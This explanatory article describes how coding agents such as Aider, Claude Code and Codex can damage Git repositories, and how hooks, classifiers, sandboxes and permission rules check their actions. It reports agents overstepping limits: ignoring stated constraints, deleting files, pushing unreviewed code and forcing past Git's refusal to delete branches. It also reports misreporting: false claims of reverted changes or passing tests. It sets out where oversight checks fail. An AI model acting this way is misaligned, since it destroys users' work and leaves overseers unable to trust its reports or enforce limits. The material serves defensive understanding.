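# Coding agents and repository risk: how hooks and wrappers check an action before it runs

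## What can Aider, Claude Code and Codex do to a repository?

A coding agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with access to a project's files and, in most tools, to a command line. Programmers use coding agents to fix bugs, write tests and change many files at once. They usually work in a repository, a project folder where Git, a version-control program, records the history of changes. Three well-known agents are Claude Code from the AI company Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, and Aider, an open-source program for the terminal.

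An agent that can edit files and run commands can overwrite work that exists nowhere else, commit a password, or publish code that nobody has approved. Programmers made these mistakes before agents existed, but an agent can run many commands in an afternoon, often without anyone reading them first.

Toolmakers and users have added checks on the agent's actions. A hook in the agent program can inspect a command before it runs. A wrapper can replace the `git` command and refuse certain arguments. Git also has its own hooks, and the server that receives the code can reject it. How much these checks matter depends on what the agent is allowed to do without them and how hard the result is to reverse.

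### The agent loop

The model only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, does everything else. Claude Code, the Codex command-line tool and Aider are all harnesses. The harness sends the model the user's request, some context from the project and a description of the available tools. The model's answer may contain a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this shell command" or "write this text to this file". The harness carries out or rejects the request, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. In Codex, this loop ends when the task is complete or the user cancels it, according to OpenAI's *Codex Manual*.

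To fix a failing test, the model might first issue a command to run the test. The harness runs it and returns the error message. The model then issues commands to read the file named in the error, make an edit and rerun the test. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) describes Claude Code as a loop of this kind with many capabilities, including file and shell access, browser control, scheduled runs in the cloud and connections to outside services. Aider is much narrower. Its model mainly proposes edits, which Aider writes to the files and commits.

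Many tool calls, such as reading a file, change nothing. A side effect is a change that outlasts the call, such as an altered file, a new commit or a new branch on a server. The model can reach the disk only through the harness, so a natural time to check a tool call is after the model requests it and before the harness runs it. Claude Code has an agent hook at this point called PreToolUse. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, it fires before a tool call executes and can block it.

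A check made before a command runs inspects the command, but not everything the command sets off. When the model issues `npm test`, the harness starts one process, and the project's test script may then delete files or run Git with no further tool call. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* gives a similar warning about Claude Code's rules for reading and editing files. The rules cover the built-in file tools and the file commands that Claude Code recognises in the shell, but not a Python or Node script that opens files on its own.

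Written instructions are weaker still. Users often put a line such as "never push to main" in a project file that the harness loads for the model (`CLAUDE.md` for Claude Code, `AGENTS.md` for Codex). In any harness, such a line influences what the model asks for but has no effect on what the harness will carry out. Anthropic likewise says that Claude Code, not the model, enforces permission rules. Soldani's judgement, as one practitioner, is that confusing advice with enforced limits is the most common cause of loss of control over these systems.

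### The parts of Git that matter

The working tree is the folder of files that a person or an agent edits. A hidden directory inside it, `.git`, holds everything Git has recorded. This includes the index, or staging area, which contains the material for the next commit. `git add` copies a file's current content into the index, and `git commit` creates a commit from the index.

A commit is a snapshot of every file that Git tracks, together with a message and a pointer to the previous commit. It also names an author, who wrote the change, and a committer, who recorded it. These are usually the same person, but the difference matters for Aider. Git identifies each commit by a hash, a long number computed from the commit's content, so nobody can alter a commit in place. Amending a commit creates a new one and leaves the old one behind.

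Untracked files are files that nobody has ever added to Git, so Git holds no copy of them. They include new files the programmer has not added yet, and local settings and password files that the project keeps out of Git on purpose.

A branch is a name that points to one commit. Each new commit moves the name forward, and commands such as `git reset` can move it somewhere else. The commits it pointed to before do not disappear at once. Git records every position a branch has had in a log called the reflog, and anyone who finds the old position there can put the branch back. By default the entries last 90 days, or 30 days for commits that the branch no longer leads to. The reflog is kept only on the machine where the changes happened, not in other copies of the repository.

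A remote is another copy of the repository, usually on a hosting service such as GitHub. `git push` uploads the commits that the remote lacks and moves the remote's branch to match the local one. An ordinary push succeeds only if the local branch contains every commit already on the remote branch. A force push skips this check and can remove other people's commits from the branch. Hosting services also provide pull requests, which are proposals to merge one branch into another. Colleagues can read and approve the change there before it is merged.

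Git can also run a project's own scripts, called hooks, at fixed points. The pre-commit hook runs before Git records a commit and can block it. Teams use it to check formatting and scan for passwords.

### How hard each change is to reverse

The table lists the main kinds of damage, from the easiest to repair to the hardest.

| Change | Where the earlier state survives | What recovery needs |
|---|---|---|
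| Edit to a committed file | In the last commit | `git restore` on that file |
| Local branch moved or rewritten | In the old commits, which the reflog lists | The old commit's hash, before Git clears the commit away |
| Remote branch overwritten by a force push | In any clone that has the old commits | Someone with such a clone and the right to push the old position back |
| `.git` directory deleted | On the remote, up to the last push | A fresh clone; for unpushed commits and the reflog, a backup |
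| Edit on top of uncommitted work | Nowhere in Git, unless the user had staged it | The editor's own history, or a backup |
| Untracked files deleted | Nowhere in Git | A backup or a file-system snapshot |
| Push to a public remote | Nothing restores the secrecy | Replacement of every exposed password or key; copies may persist |

A user can often repair a rewritten branch in a few minutes because Git has stored the original commits. An edit that looks routine can permanently erase ten lines typed since the last commit if Git never stored them. Staging is enough to store them, because `git add` puts a copy of the file into `.git`. A patient user can recover that copy with `git fsck` even if no commit followed.

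Deleting `.git` falls in between. The files in the working tree survive, and the programmer can recover the history up to the last push from the remote. The lost history is small for someone who pushes every hour, but could be two weeks' worth on an unpushed branch. Any changes set aside with `git stash` are also lost.

Some commands can do two kinds of damage at once. `git reset --hard` moves the branch, which can be undone using the reflog, but it also replaces tracked files with their committed versions, which destroys any uncommitted edits in them. The command is close to harmless when the working tree is clean.

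In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions instead of the user. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists `git reset --hard`, `git restore .`, `git clean -fd` and `git stash drop` among the commands the classifier blocks by default, on the presumption that they would discard uncommitted changes. Before such a command, Claude Code runs `git status` and passes the output to the classifier, so that its decision can take into account what would be lost. The classifier also blocks `git commit --amend` if Claude did not create the commit during the session or if the commit has already been pushed. It allows a change to the message alone, provided that nothing new is staged and Claude created the commit during the session. Amending a pushed commit makes the local and remote branches diverge, and reconciling them usually involves a force push.

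Publication is a different sort of harm because a backup can't undo it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports research that graded agent sessions for severity. A fully reversible action inside the workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, scored 0, and deleting rows from a production database scored 7. The example for the top score of 10 was a leak of a company's entire source code.

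Every recovery route in the table also depends on somebody noticing the loss in time. Reflog entries expire, editors discard old history, and a colleague may already have updated their clone.

### What the tools do by default

Aider is more closely integrated with Git than Claude Code or Codex. According to Aider's *Git integration* documentation, the program commits every edit with a descriptive message. If the user has uncommitted changes in a file, Aider commits those separately before editing it. If the folder has no repository, Aider asks to create one. The command `/undo` discards the last change, `/diff` shows the changes since the user's last message, and `/git` runs any raw Git command.

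Judged by the table, this is a good policy because it moves the agent's edits, and the user's work in the same files, from the rows where Git holds no copy to the row where one command restores them. The user can turn it off partly or completely. `--no-auto-commits` stops Aider from committing its own edits, `--no-dirty-commits` stops it from committing the user's, and `--no-git` stops it from using Git at all, in which case Aider advises the user to keep backups.

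Aider's automatic commits put half-finished work into the branch's history at a moment the user did not choose, under a message written by a model. Aider gets that message by sending the changes and the chat history to a second model, the "weak model". It also skips pre-commit hooks by passing Git the `--no-verify` flag, unless the user sets `--git-commit-verify`. A plausible reason is that hooks written for finished work would reject many intermediate commits. But if a team's only password scan is a pre-commit hook, it won't run on Aider's commits by default. Aider documents no automatic push, so the commits stay on the machine until the user pushes them, for instance with `/git push`.

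Claude Code has no commit policy of this sort. According to the deployment service DeployHQ's guide *Claude Code Git & Source Control*, it runs the ordinary `git` program on the user's machine and uses the user's Git configuration and hooks. The model decides when to commit, what to include and when to push. It generates shell commands for these actions, and the permission settings determine which ones run.

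Claude Code's default permission mode changed during 2026. When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March, every file write and shell command needed the user's approval by default, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). In August, Anthropic announced auto mode as the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. From version 2.1.283, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode on every plan, except for organisations under Anthropic's configuration for health data. The older arrangement remains available as Manual mode, in which Claude Code asks before most edits, shell commands and network requests but runs the read-only forms of Git commands without asking.

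In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can edit files in the working directory without review, except on protected paths such as `.git`. Writes to those paths go to a classifier, as do shell commands, unless they are read-only or a permission rule already covers them. The classifier lets the agent push to any branch of the repository it is working in, including the default branch, unless the content falls under another block, such as the one on secrets leaving the repository. It separately judges pushes to branches whose names suggest they are used for publishing, such as `production` or `gh-pages`. It blocks force pushes and any attempt to point the repository at a new remote that the user has not named.

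Before version 2.1.203, Claude Code's classifier blocked every direct push to the default branch. The rule is now looser, so advice from early 2026 may describe a block that no longer occurs.

If a user types "don't push" into the conversation, the classifier treats it as a reason to block a push. But the classifier reads that message from the transcript at each check, and Anthropic warns that the instruction can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. A deny rule still applies after the conversation is shortened. The sample configuration in Anthropic's documentation includes the deny rule `Bash(git push *)` and the allow rule `Bash(git * main)`, which is meant for commands like `git merge main` but also matches `git push origin main`. Claude Code still blocks that push because it applies deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules.

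Codex limits what a command can access and asks for approval when a command needs more access. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* in May 2026, a local session in a version-controlled folder runs commands by default in a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces. Commands can write to the project folder and temporary directories but have no network access. Within those limits, Codex edits files and runs commands without asking. For a folder without version control, it recommends read-only mode, which fits the table above because such a folder has no earlier commit to go back to.

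Codex's sandbox keeps `.git` and everything under it read-only, which protects the branches and the reflog from a stray command. A commit needs approval because Git has to write to `.git` to record it, and a push needs approval because it uses the network. Approval requests go to the user by default, but OpenAI also offers a setting that sends them to a reviewer model. The working tree has to be writable for the agent to be useful, so uncommitted edits and untracked files there remain exposed.

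Codex can also work in the cloud. It then clones the repository into an isolated container, according to OpenAI, and cannot reach the user's own folder. During the agent phase, the container has no internet access unless the user enables it.

Some users change the default settings. Codex has a flag, `--yolo` for short, that removes both the sandbox and the approvals, and Claude Code has a `bypassPermissions` mode that drops almost all prompts. Anthropic recommends this mode only for isolated containers and virtual machines, but reported in its August 2026 announcement that 25% of interactive sessions started in it.

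The tools also differ in how they label their commits. Aider appends "(aider)" to both the author's and the committer's name when it wrote the change, and only to the committer's name when it just committed the user's work. An option replaces this with a "Co-authored-by" line at the end of the commit message, so a search of the history for Aider's commits needs to cover both forms. Claude Code adds a "Co-authored-by" line by default. VelvetShark, a personal blog, shows one that names Claude Opus 5.5, and mentions a "Generated with Claude Code" line in pull requests; one setting removes both. *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a Codex setting, `commit_attribution`, that holds the text of the line. A team can keep this setting in the repository so that everyone's commits carry the same label, and an empty value turns the label off.

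These labels help trace an accident, but they are weak evidence. The user can switch them off, so a commit without one may still come from an agent. They are also plain text that anybody can type.

### One request, three tools

Suppose a user gives each tool the same request, "fix the failing test and push". The bug is in `parser.py`, where the user also has a half-finished, uncommitted edit. The project has a pre-commit hook that scans for passwords. Claude Code runs in auto mode in a terminal, Codex runs locally, and all other settings are the defaults. A typical run would have these side effects, in this order.

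| Stage | Aider | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | The user supplies the error message | The classifier reviews the command; the test may write files | The test runs in the sandbox and may write files there |
| Before the edit | Aider commits the user's half-finished edit and skips the hook | No side effect | No side effect |
| Edit | The fix goes into `parser.py` | The fix goes into `parser.py`, among the user's uncommitted changes | As in Claude Code |
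| Commit | Aider commits the fix and skips the hook | The classifier reviews the command; Git runs the hook and records the commit | The user approves; Git runs the hook and records the commit |
| Push | The user enters `/git push`; two commits reach the remote | The classifier reviews the command; one commit reaches the remote | The user approves; one commit reaches the remote |

Aider's `git push` uploads every commit on the branch that the remote lacks, including the half-finished edit that Aider committed for safekeeping. The password scan did not run on either commit. If the user had temporarily typed a real password into `parser.py`, it is now on the remote, and undoing the commit locally does not remove the remote's copy. The user can avoid this by reading the list of unpushed commits before pushing, or by running Aider with `--git-commit-verify`.

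In Claude Code and Codex, the user's half-finished edit can end up in the same commit as the fix, because `git add parser.py` stages all the changes in the file. The commit message then mentions only the fix, although the commit also contains unrelated and perhaps broken code. Git allows an agent to stage selected lines, and a careful model may do so, but none of these defaults requires it. The pre-commit hook still scans whatever is committed. A more serious problem can occur earlier, when the agent edits the file. If the fix replaces the lines the user was working on, Git has no copy of them.

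The tools also differ in which steps the user decides on. With Aider, the user decides whether to push. With Codex, the user decides whether to commit and then whether to push, although a model that combines the two in one shell command would presumably need only one approval. With Claude Code in auto mode, the user doesn't have to approve anything after the original request unless the classifier flags an action. A user who wants to approve pushes can keep auto mode and add an ask rule for `git push`, which still triggers a prompt according to Anthropic's documentation.

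In an automated pipeline, the same request to Claude Code would probably stop at the test command and leave the repository unchanged. According to Anthropic, in version 2.1.302 and later, the non-interactive command `claude -p` starts in Manual mode and denies any call that would need approval, unless the user has arranged approval in advance, for instance with an allow rule. To let the request go further, the user must decide beforehand which commands may run, including whether to allow `git push`.

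## How do agents destroy or damage work in a repository?

Most mistakes by coding agents waste the user's time but don't damage files. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed logs of 20,574 sessions, the latest from April 2026, across 1,639 repositories. It found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. In 90.50% of these, the developer lost only effort or trust. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build. Only 11 episodes, or 0.07%, caused damage that was hard to reverse, including one in which an agent rewrote the Git history and deleted uncommitted work.

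Eleven episodes in 20,574 sessions is about one in 1,900, but the true rate could be well above or below that. A language model assigned the severity labels, and it matched the experts' labels in only 64% of a sample. The study also depends on what developers typed into the chat. If someone later noticed a missing file and restored it from a backup without mentioning it there, the episode does not appear. All the developers had chosen to publish their logs, so the sample contains few private or company projects.

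Coding agents can damage the state of a project as well as its code, for instance by committing to the wrong branch. This happened in 31.03% of damaging episodes in terminal sessions, compared with 12.70% in code editors. Tang and colleagues think the share is probably higher in the terminal because agents there get a wider range of jobs, including deployment and version control.

### What users report

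For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) studied user complaints instead of sessions. They collected 16,586 GitHub issues (public reports that users file with a project) from the repositories of 13 coding models and tools. Three language models voted on which issues described a safety failure, and 789 remained. Three people then read those and removed setup errors, feature requests and ordinary bugs, which left 547 failures, all from everyday work with no attacker involved.

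To categorise the failures, one researcher first labelled 118 issues without a fixed list, noting what the user wanted, what the agent did and what resulted, then built categories from these notes and earlier research. Two more people practised on 100 issues and then labelled 30 and 39 issues on their own. Their labels matched the first researcher's almost perfectly, scoring 0.93 and 1.00 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. The three then labelled the remaining issues independently and resolved every disagreement through discussion. An issue could have several labels, so the counts overlap.

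In the largest category, with 221 issues, the agent violated an instruction or constraint. The next largest, with 134, was destructive operations, meaning irreversible commands that delete data, code or system files without authorisation. In a separate count by consequence, 170 issues involved some loss of data. The researchers rated 326 of the 547 issues critical or high on a five-point severity scale. They rated 150 critical, meaning immediate and irreversible harm, and 176 high, meaning severe harm that somebody could repair with a lot of manual work. Over 65% of the failures happened while the agent was fixing bugs or doing setup and configuration.

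In issue 6787 of Claude Code's tracker, a user reported that during an eight-hour debugging session the agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code and added 555 lines that did not work. The whole system stopped functioning, and the user estimated that the session compromised 23 days of development. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute the loss to the agent's inability to backtrack. It kept replacing code instead of returning to a version that worked.

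Every step in such a session can look harmless. Bug fixes often delete lines, and a check for commands like `rm` or `git reset` would catch nothing if the agent made its changes through ordinary file edits. The amount of work lost then depends on when the last commit was made. Committing at each working state would reduce a loss of 23 days to hours at most.

These figures show what kinds of failure occur, but not how often. People don't file issues about sessions that went well, so the failure rate can't be calculated from them. People are also more likely to report a deleted project than a clumsy edit. Bug fixing may lead the list simply because programmers use agents for it so much, and Claude Code supplies many of the issues because it is popular and has a busy tracker. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge these limitations, but they also write that the risk of catastrophic failure rises directly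 with an agent's autonomy, which a collection of issue reports can't establish.

Comparing the two studies shows the effect of this selection. Irreversible harm makes up 27% of the confirmed issues on GitHub, but hard-to-reverse damage makes up only 0.07% of the episodes in recorded sessions. The definitions differ, but not by enough to explain the gap. The most common failure in both studies is the violation of a stated constraint, at 40.4% of issues and 38.33% of episodes.

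Accidental damage has three main causes. First, the request may not specify which branch or folder the user means, and the agent picks the wrong one. Second, the agent may have the right target but misunderstand the environment, for example by not realizing that a folder links to another one. Third, the agent may break a rule that the user clearly stated. Each cause needs a different remedy. A more exact request keeps the agent from picking the wrong target but doesn't help with a hidden link between folders, and repeating a rule helps little if the agent has already ignored it.

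Tang and colleagues labelled the causes of all episodes, including harmless ones, so their figures give only a rough idea of the proportions among harmful ones. They attributed 15.36% to an unclear instruction, 11.11% to the agent acting before it had gathered enough information about the project, and 36.49% to the agent not following a clear instruction. They could not determine the cause from the log in 26.85% of episodes.

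### A misread target

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested what agents do when a request is vague. Their benchmark, UnderspecBench, has 69 task families from DevOps (the work of building, releasing and running software), each based on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the behaviour of a real tool. Eight of the families concern the state of a repository, although the best-known accidents the paper cites, at Replit and PocketOS, were deletions of production databases rather than repository losses.

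For each family, the researchers wrote one fully explicit instruction and derived 31 variants from it, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The variants differ in how clearly they state the action, how exactly they name the object, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to shared or production systems. The files, tools and correct action stay the same, so any difference in behaviour comes from the wording. The agents worked in isolated containers with confirmation switched off. After each run, a program compared the state before and after, then checked the differences against a list of what the agent should have changed and what it should have left alone.

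A run counts as Wrong Target if the agent acted on an object other than the intended one. It counts as OverScope if the agent did more than the task required, even on the right object, for example by using a broader or more destructive command. A run can be both. It counts as a safe success if the agent performed the intended action and the run was neither Wrong Target nor OverScope.

One of the families involves deleting stale branches. Suppose a repository has three old local branches (the names are invented). `login-fix` and `login-test` are both merged, and the user wants to delete `login-fix` but still needs `login-test`. `export-draft` holds a colleague's unmerged commits. Under the benchmark's definitions, the possible actions would score roughly as follows.

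| What the agent does | Score |
|---|---|
| `git branch -d login-fix` | Safe success |
| `git branch -d login-test` | Wrong Target |
| Deletes `login-fix` locally and on the remote | OverScope |
| `git branch -D login-fix login-test export-draft` | Wrong Target and OverScope |
| Asks which branch the user means | No action |

An agent can delete the wrong branch when the user's request is ambiguous. "Delete the local branch `login-fix`" identifies one branch, but "delete the old branch" could fit three. The agent might reasonably list them by date and choose the oldest, but the user may have meant another. Git offers some protection because `git branch -d` normally refuses to delete a branch with unmerged commits. However, `git branch -D` overrides the refusal, and an agent that treats the refusal as an error to get around may try it next.

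Deleting the wrong branch is usually reversible. Git prints the hash of the branch's last commit when it deletes the branch, and `git branch export-draft <hash>` restores a branch named `export-draft`. Git also deletes the branch's reflog, so the hash in the session transcript may be the quickest way to find the commit. Also deleting the remote copy removes another place to recover the branch from.

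The benchmark's headline result is that 55.8–67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary, but Ji and colleagues count only runs in which the agent acted. The paper's abstract leaves out that condition. As a share of all runs, the range is 27.0–46.3%. OpenCode, an open-source harness that can run different models, appears in three of the five configurations.

| Configuration | Agent acted, % of all runs | Crossed a boundary, % of all runs | Crossed a boundary, % of acted runs |
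|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4 | 27.0 | 55.8 |
| OpenCode with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7 | 27.9 | 58.5 |
| OpenCode with Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5 | 32.2 | 56.0 |
| Codex with Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1 | 32.6 | 67.8 |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0 | 46.3 | 55.8 |

DeepSeek-v4 crossed a boundary in far more runs than Claude Code did because it acted much more often. When they did act, the two were equally likely to cross one. DeepSeek-v4 asked a question in only 1.7% of runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked in 44.5%. The harness also affects how often a model asks. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect this is because Codex gives the model an explicit way to ask the user, but they haven't tested it.

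The biggest factor was how precisely the instruction named its target. Among runs where the agent acted, safe success fell from 67.9% when the instruction named a unique object to 8.6% when it was vaguest, and the share that hit the wrong target rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. Describing the action unclearly had a smaller effect, lowering safe success from 50.9% to 29.4%. A user can therefore prevent many errors by giving the full name of the branch or folder, but even with a named target, 31.4% of runs where the agent acted went beyond the necessary scope.

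The test's design partly explains the fall to 8.6%. If several objects fit the description and only one counts as correct, an agent that acts will often be wrong however capable it is. It is more worrying that agents still acted in 59.5% of runs with the vaguest wording, compared with 70.9% when the target was named. These averages give more weight to DeepSeek-v4. Claude Code was more cautious, acting in 65.3% of runs with a named target and 36.4% with the vaguest wording.

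Signs that an operation could cause wider damage barely changed how agents behaved. They acted in 64.0% of runs when the wording placed the operation on a shared or production system, and in 65.5% when the effects were contained. Among the runs where they acted, the safe success rates were 43.0% and 42.4%, respectively. A careful person would slow down, or at least ask, before acting on a shared or production system. The effect was close to zero in all five configurations, but this part of the test had only two levels, so it is a weaker comparison than the one for targets.

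OverScope rates were highest for infrastructure (77.2%) and for deployment and traffic control (59.8%), where one setting can affect a whole system. Rates were lower in the other seven areas, from 14.4% to 37.6%. These areas include repository state, where deleting the wrong branch affects only that branch.

The percentages may not carry over to the agents people use now. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small models, and stronger models have since overtaken all three that the researchers tested. With confirmation on, a person might also have stopped some of the actions. In Tang and colleagues' sessions, the number of episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, which suggests some improvement. The fall reflects both better models and a shift towards terminal sessions, which have fewer episodes per message, so it doesn't show how much the models themselves improved.

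### A misunderstood environment

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer had given the agent eleven repairs to software for analysing historical stock-options data. The agent was supposed to change only copies of the files. Ten repairs went smoothly. The last one involved rebuilding the "mirror", a copy of the project used for testing.

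The old mirror contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows folder that looks like any other but leads to a different folder on the computer. These junctions led back to the live project, so any program that deleted the contents of one deleted live files.

TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* explains that the project's own script for building the mirror could not refresh an existing one. The agent therefore wrote a new script to clear out the old mirror first. The new script had a guard to stop it from following links out of the folder, but the guard did not work. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* says this was because the guard checked for symbolic links, and a junction is a different kind of link. TechRadar says the guard protected the junction folders themselves but not the folders nested below them. It is unclear from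 the reports which is right, but the first explanation is plausible. Python, the script's language, has separate functions for recognising symbolic links and junctions, so it is easy to write a check that looks complete but misses junctions.

The script followed the junctions into the live project and deleted the files it found there. It removed 55,550 files, 48,218 more than the 7,332 in the mirror that it was meant to delete. A trial run that only counted the files would have exposed the problem, because the count would have been more than seven times the expected number.

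The script also destroyed most of the local Git repository. It deleted `.git/objects`, where Git keeps the contents of files and commits, `.git/refs`, which records where each branch points, and `.git/logs`, which holds the reflog. The index survived and still listed 7,221 paths, but it holds only names and hashes, so Git could not restore any of the files. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) points out that a local repository is not an independent backup, because one operation can destroy both the files and their history.

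The agent noticed the damage and wrote to the developer: "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something." By then, nothing was left that an undo command could use to reverse the damage.

Many of the 1,400 or so replies on Reddit blamed the developer for not pushing to GitHub, which the developer admitted to not using properly. That criticism is only partly right, because a remote would have saved only the files that Git tracked. If the index listed 7,221 paths, Git was tracking at most about 15% of the number of files that disappeared. The rest may have been large data files that the project kept out of Git.

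All of these accounts go back to one developer's Reddit post, which has since disappeared, and there is no independent confirmation of the numbers. The news reports also disagree about the 7,332 files. TechRadar's second article describes them as copied from an older version of the project, not as the mirror's own contents. The mechanism is still believable, because programs that delete folders were following links into the wrong place long before coding agents existed.

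Shell syntax can cause similar accidents, because a command may affect more than its author intended. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes a case in which Claude Code ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three items are project folders, but `~/` means the user's entire home directory, and the command deleted most of the files on the user's Mac. `rm -rf` deletes files without confirmation and doesn't move them to the Trash, so a repository inside the home directory would lose both its working tree and its `.git` folder.

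Newer models still make this kind of mistake. The CyberSec Guru, a security blog, describes a deletion caused by a quoting error when Claude Code, running the more recent model Fable 5, tried to clear an application's cache. Without quotation marks, the shell splits a path that contains a space into two paths, and the command may act on both. The affected work was a digital archive of inscriptions, not a code repository, and a single blog post is weak evidence, but the same error could also happen in a repository.

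An agent can also be wrong about what the index contains. Git builds each commit from the index, so if something has emptied most of it, the next commit shows nearly every file as deleted. This can happen when several sessions work in one folder, because they share one index. In *claude code ate my repo*, spikelab describes a case with the same symptoms, though the cause may differ. Git listed 876 files, with 181,122 lines, as untracked, and only 7 files remained in the repository. The author blamed one commit and thought Claude was probably involved.

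This case was fairly harmless, though it looked catastrophic. The files were still on the disk, and the earlier commits were intact. If the bad commit is the latest one, `git reset HEAD~1` moves the branch back and refills the index without touching the files. Running `git clean -fd` before that reset would have deleted almost the whole project, because the command deletes untracked files and Git would have counted nearly all of them as untracked. Users who want several sessions at once can use `git worktree` to give each one its own folder and index.

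Sometimes the misleading information comes from the project's own documentation. In another issue in Al Hasan and Biswas's collection, the agent relied on a `CLAUDE.md` file that was eight days out of date. It concluded that the login system was broken and proposed deleting working code to build something that already existed. The user caught the mistake in time. Checking the current code would have shown that the file was wrong, and Al Hasan and Biswas recommend such a check before any major change.

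### Disregard of a stated constraint

An agent can break a rule while trying to follow it. In the September case, the developer had asked for the original files to stay untouched, and the script included a guard meant to protect them. The guard failed because it did not recognise a junction, and a sterner warning would not have fixed that.

In issue 8549 from Al Hasan and Biswas's collection, a developer asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live web service and wrote, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." The agent changed the configuration file `wrangler.toml` anyway, and the system failed to start. When the developer complained, the agent claimed to have reverted the change and said that `git diff` showed no differences. According to the developer, the changes were still there. The agent also pushed code without waiting for the developer to check it.

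In the same session, the agent made a separate mistake about the environment. It added a library without checking that it would run on the hosting service, and the live system crashed. The developer had to do an emergency rollback and spent several hours on repairs. Causes often combine in this way, which is one reason both studies allow several labels for one failure.

False reports make the damage harder to repair, because the user stops looking for it. Tang and colleagues labelled 22.58% of their episodes as inaccurate reporting, in which the agent falsely claimed, for example, that a test had passed or a task was finished. In about a quarter of those, the agent also violated a constraint and reported a condition as met when it was not. An empty `git diff` doesn't show that the files are unchanged, because the plain command compares them with the index and shows nothing once the agent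 has staged or committed its changes. To check, the user has to compare the files with the last commit from before the session.

Most violations are much less serious, such as asking for confirmation after the user has told the agent not to, or turning a small database change into a full migration. Violations made up 49.49% of episodes in the terminal and 32.26% in code editors. Their share also grew over time, even as episodes of all kinds became rarer. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward passing tests more than obeying a user's restrictions, because tests are easier to score. That would explain why agents are improving faster at coding than at following rules, but it can't be tested with the session logs.

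Al Hasan and Biswas attribute 244 of the 547 failures to the model giving more weight to its main task than to a restriction such as "do not modify the database". This explanation fits the reports, but the researchers had only the users' descriptions and no record of what happened inside the model. They tried to determine whether the model or the harness was at fault in only 15 cases, and attributed 9 to the model and 6 to the harness.

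In issue 7525, a developer was building a filter to block offensive usernames, and Claude Code proposed removing the list of offensive words from the code. The developer chose "no" at the prompt but reported that the agent removed the list anyway. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute the override to the model's safety training. That training may explain why the model proposed the edit, but a model can only request an edit. If the file changed after the developer refused, either the harness failed to enforce the refusal or the model made the change through another tool call that needed no approval.

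## What do agents commit or publish that should have stayed private?

Once a commit is in a public repository, anyone can read it in a browser, clone the repository, or fork it (make a separate copy on the hosting service). A file deleted in a later commit remains in the earlier one, and existing clones and forks keep the old version even if the owner rewrites the branch and force-pushes.

Secrets can leak even from deleted copies of a repository. The cloud security firm Wiz found that 65% of the 50 AI companies it examined had leaked verified secrets on GitHub, according to ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets*. Many of the secrets were in deleted forks and individual developers' repositories, and tokens in one deleted fork gave access to a thousand private models.

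The owner of a leaked password or key has to revoke and replace it. Copies of it remain, but the service no longer accepts them. Revoking it doesn't undo what somebody has already done with it, and leaked source code or customer records can't be revoked.

There may be very little time to respond after a key leaks. The security newsletter tl;dr sec describes an experiment in which Idan Ben Ari of Cybenari left fake Amazon Web Services (AWS) keys in public places and recorded attempts to use them. Somebody tried the keys left on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, in under a minute. It took about two minutes for keys left on GitHub and on PyPI, the Python registry, and about two days for those on a web server. AWS keys are easy to recognise, so an ordinary database password might go unnoticed for longer.

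### From an approved command to a public file

In November 2026, the security company Apiiro reported that Claude Code had been saving passwords and keys in a settings file that many developers then published. When Claude Code asks whether it may run a shell command, the user can choose "Yes, and don't ask again". Claude Code then saves an allow rule in `.claude/settings.local.json`, inside the project folder. Some rules are patterns that cover many commands, but others contain the exact text of one command. An exact rule includes any secret in the command, in plain text, according to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*.

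The first two examples in the table adapt a case from *37 Credentials in a JSON File I Thought Was Just Config* (2026), and the other two come from GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file*.

| Approved command | What the rule contains | Secret in the file? |
|---|---|---|
| `API_KEY="abc123" node deploy.js` | The whole command | Yes |
| `node deploy.js`, with the key already set in the shell | The whole command | No |
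| A `curl` request with an access token in its header | The whole command | Yes |
| `npm test` | A pattern, `npm test:*` | No |

The model writes most commands, and it can copy a password into one from the conversation or from a file it has read. A user tired of prompts can easily miss the password. A blog post on ironPeak describes glancing at each prompt for half a second before allowing it, and later noticing that the settings file, secrets included, was in a commit.

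Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with two current models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, and concluded that it comes from Claude Code rather than the model. A more careful model might put fewer passwords into commands, but Claude Code would still save any it included.

### What Apiiro counted

Apiiro searched public GitHub from 1 to 3 November and found 104,185 copies of the settings file in 103,617 repositories, according to Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026). About 1.1% of the copies (1,122) held at least one secret, and those copies held 1,379 different secrets in total.

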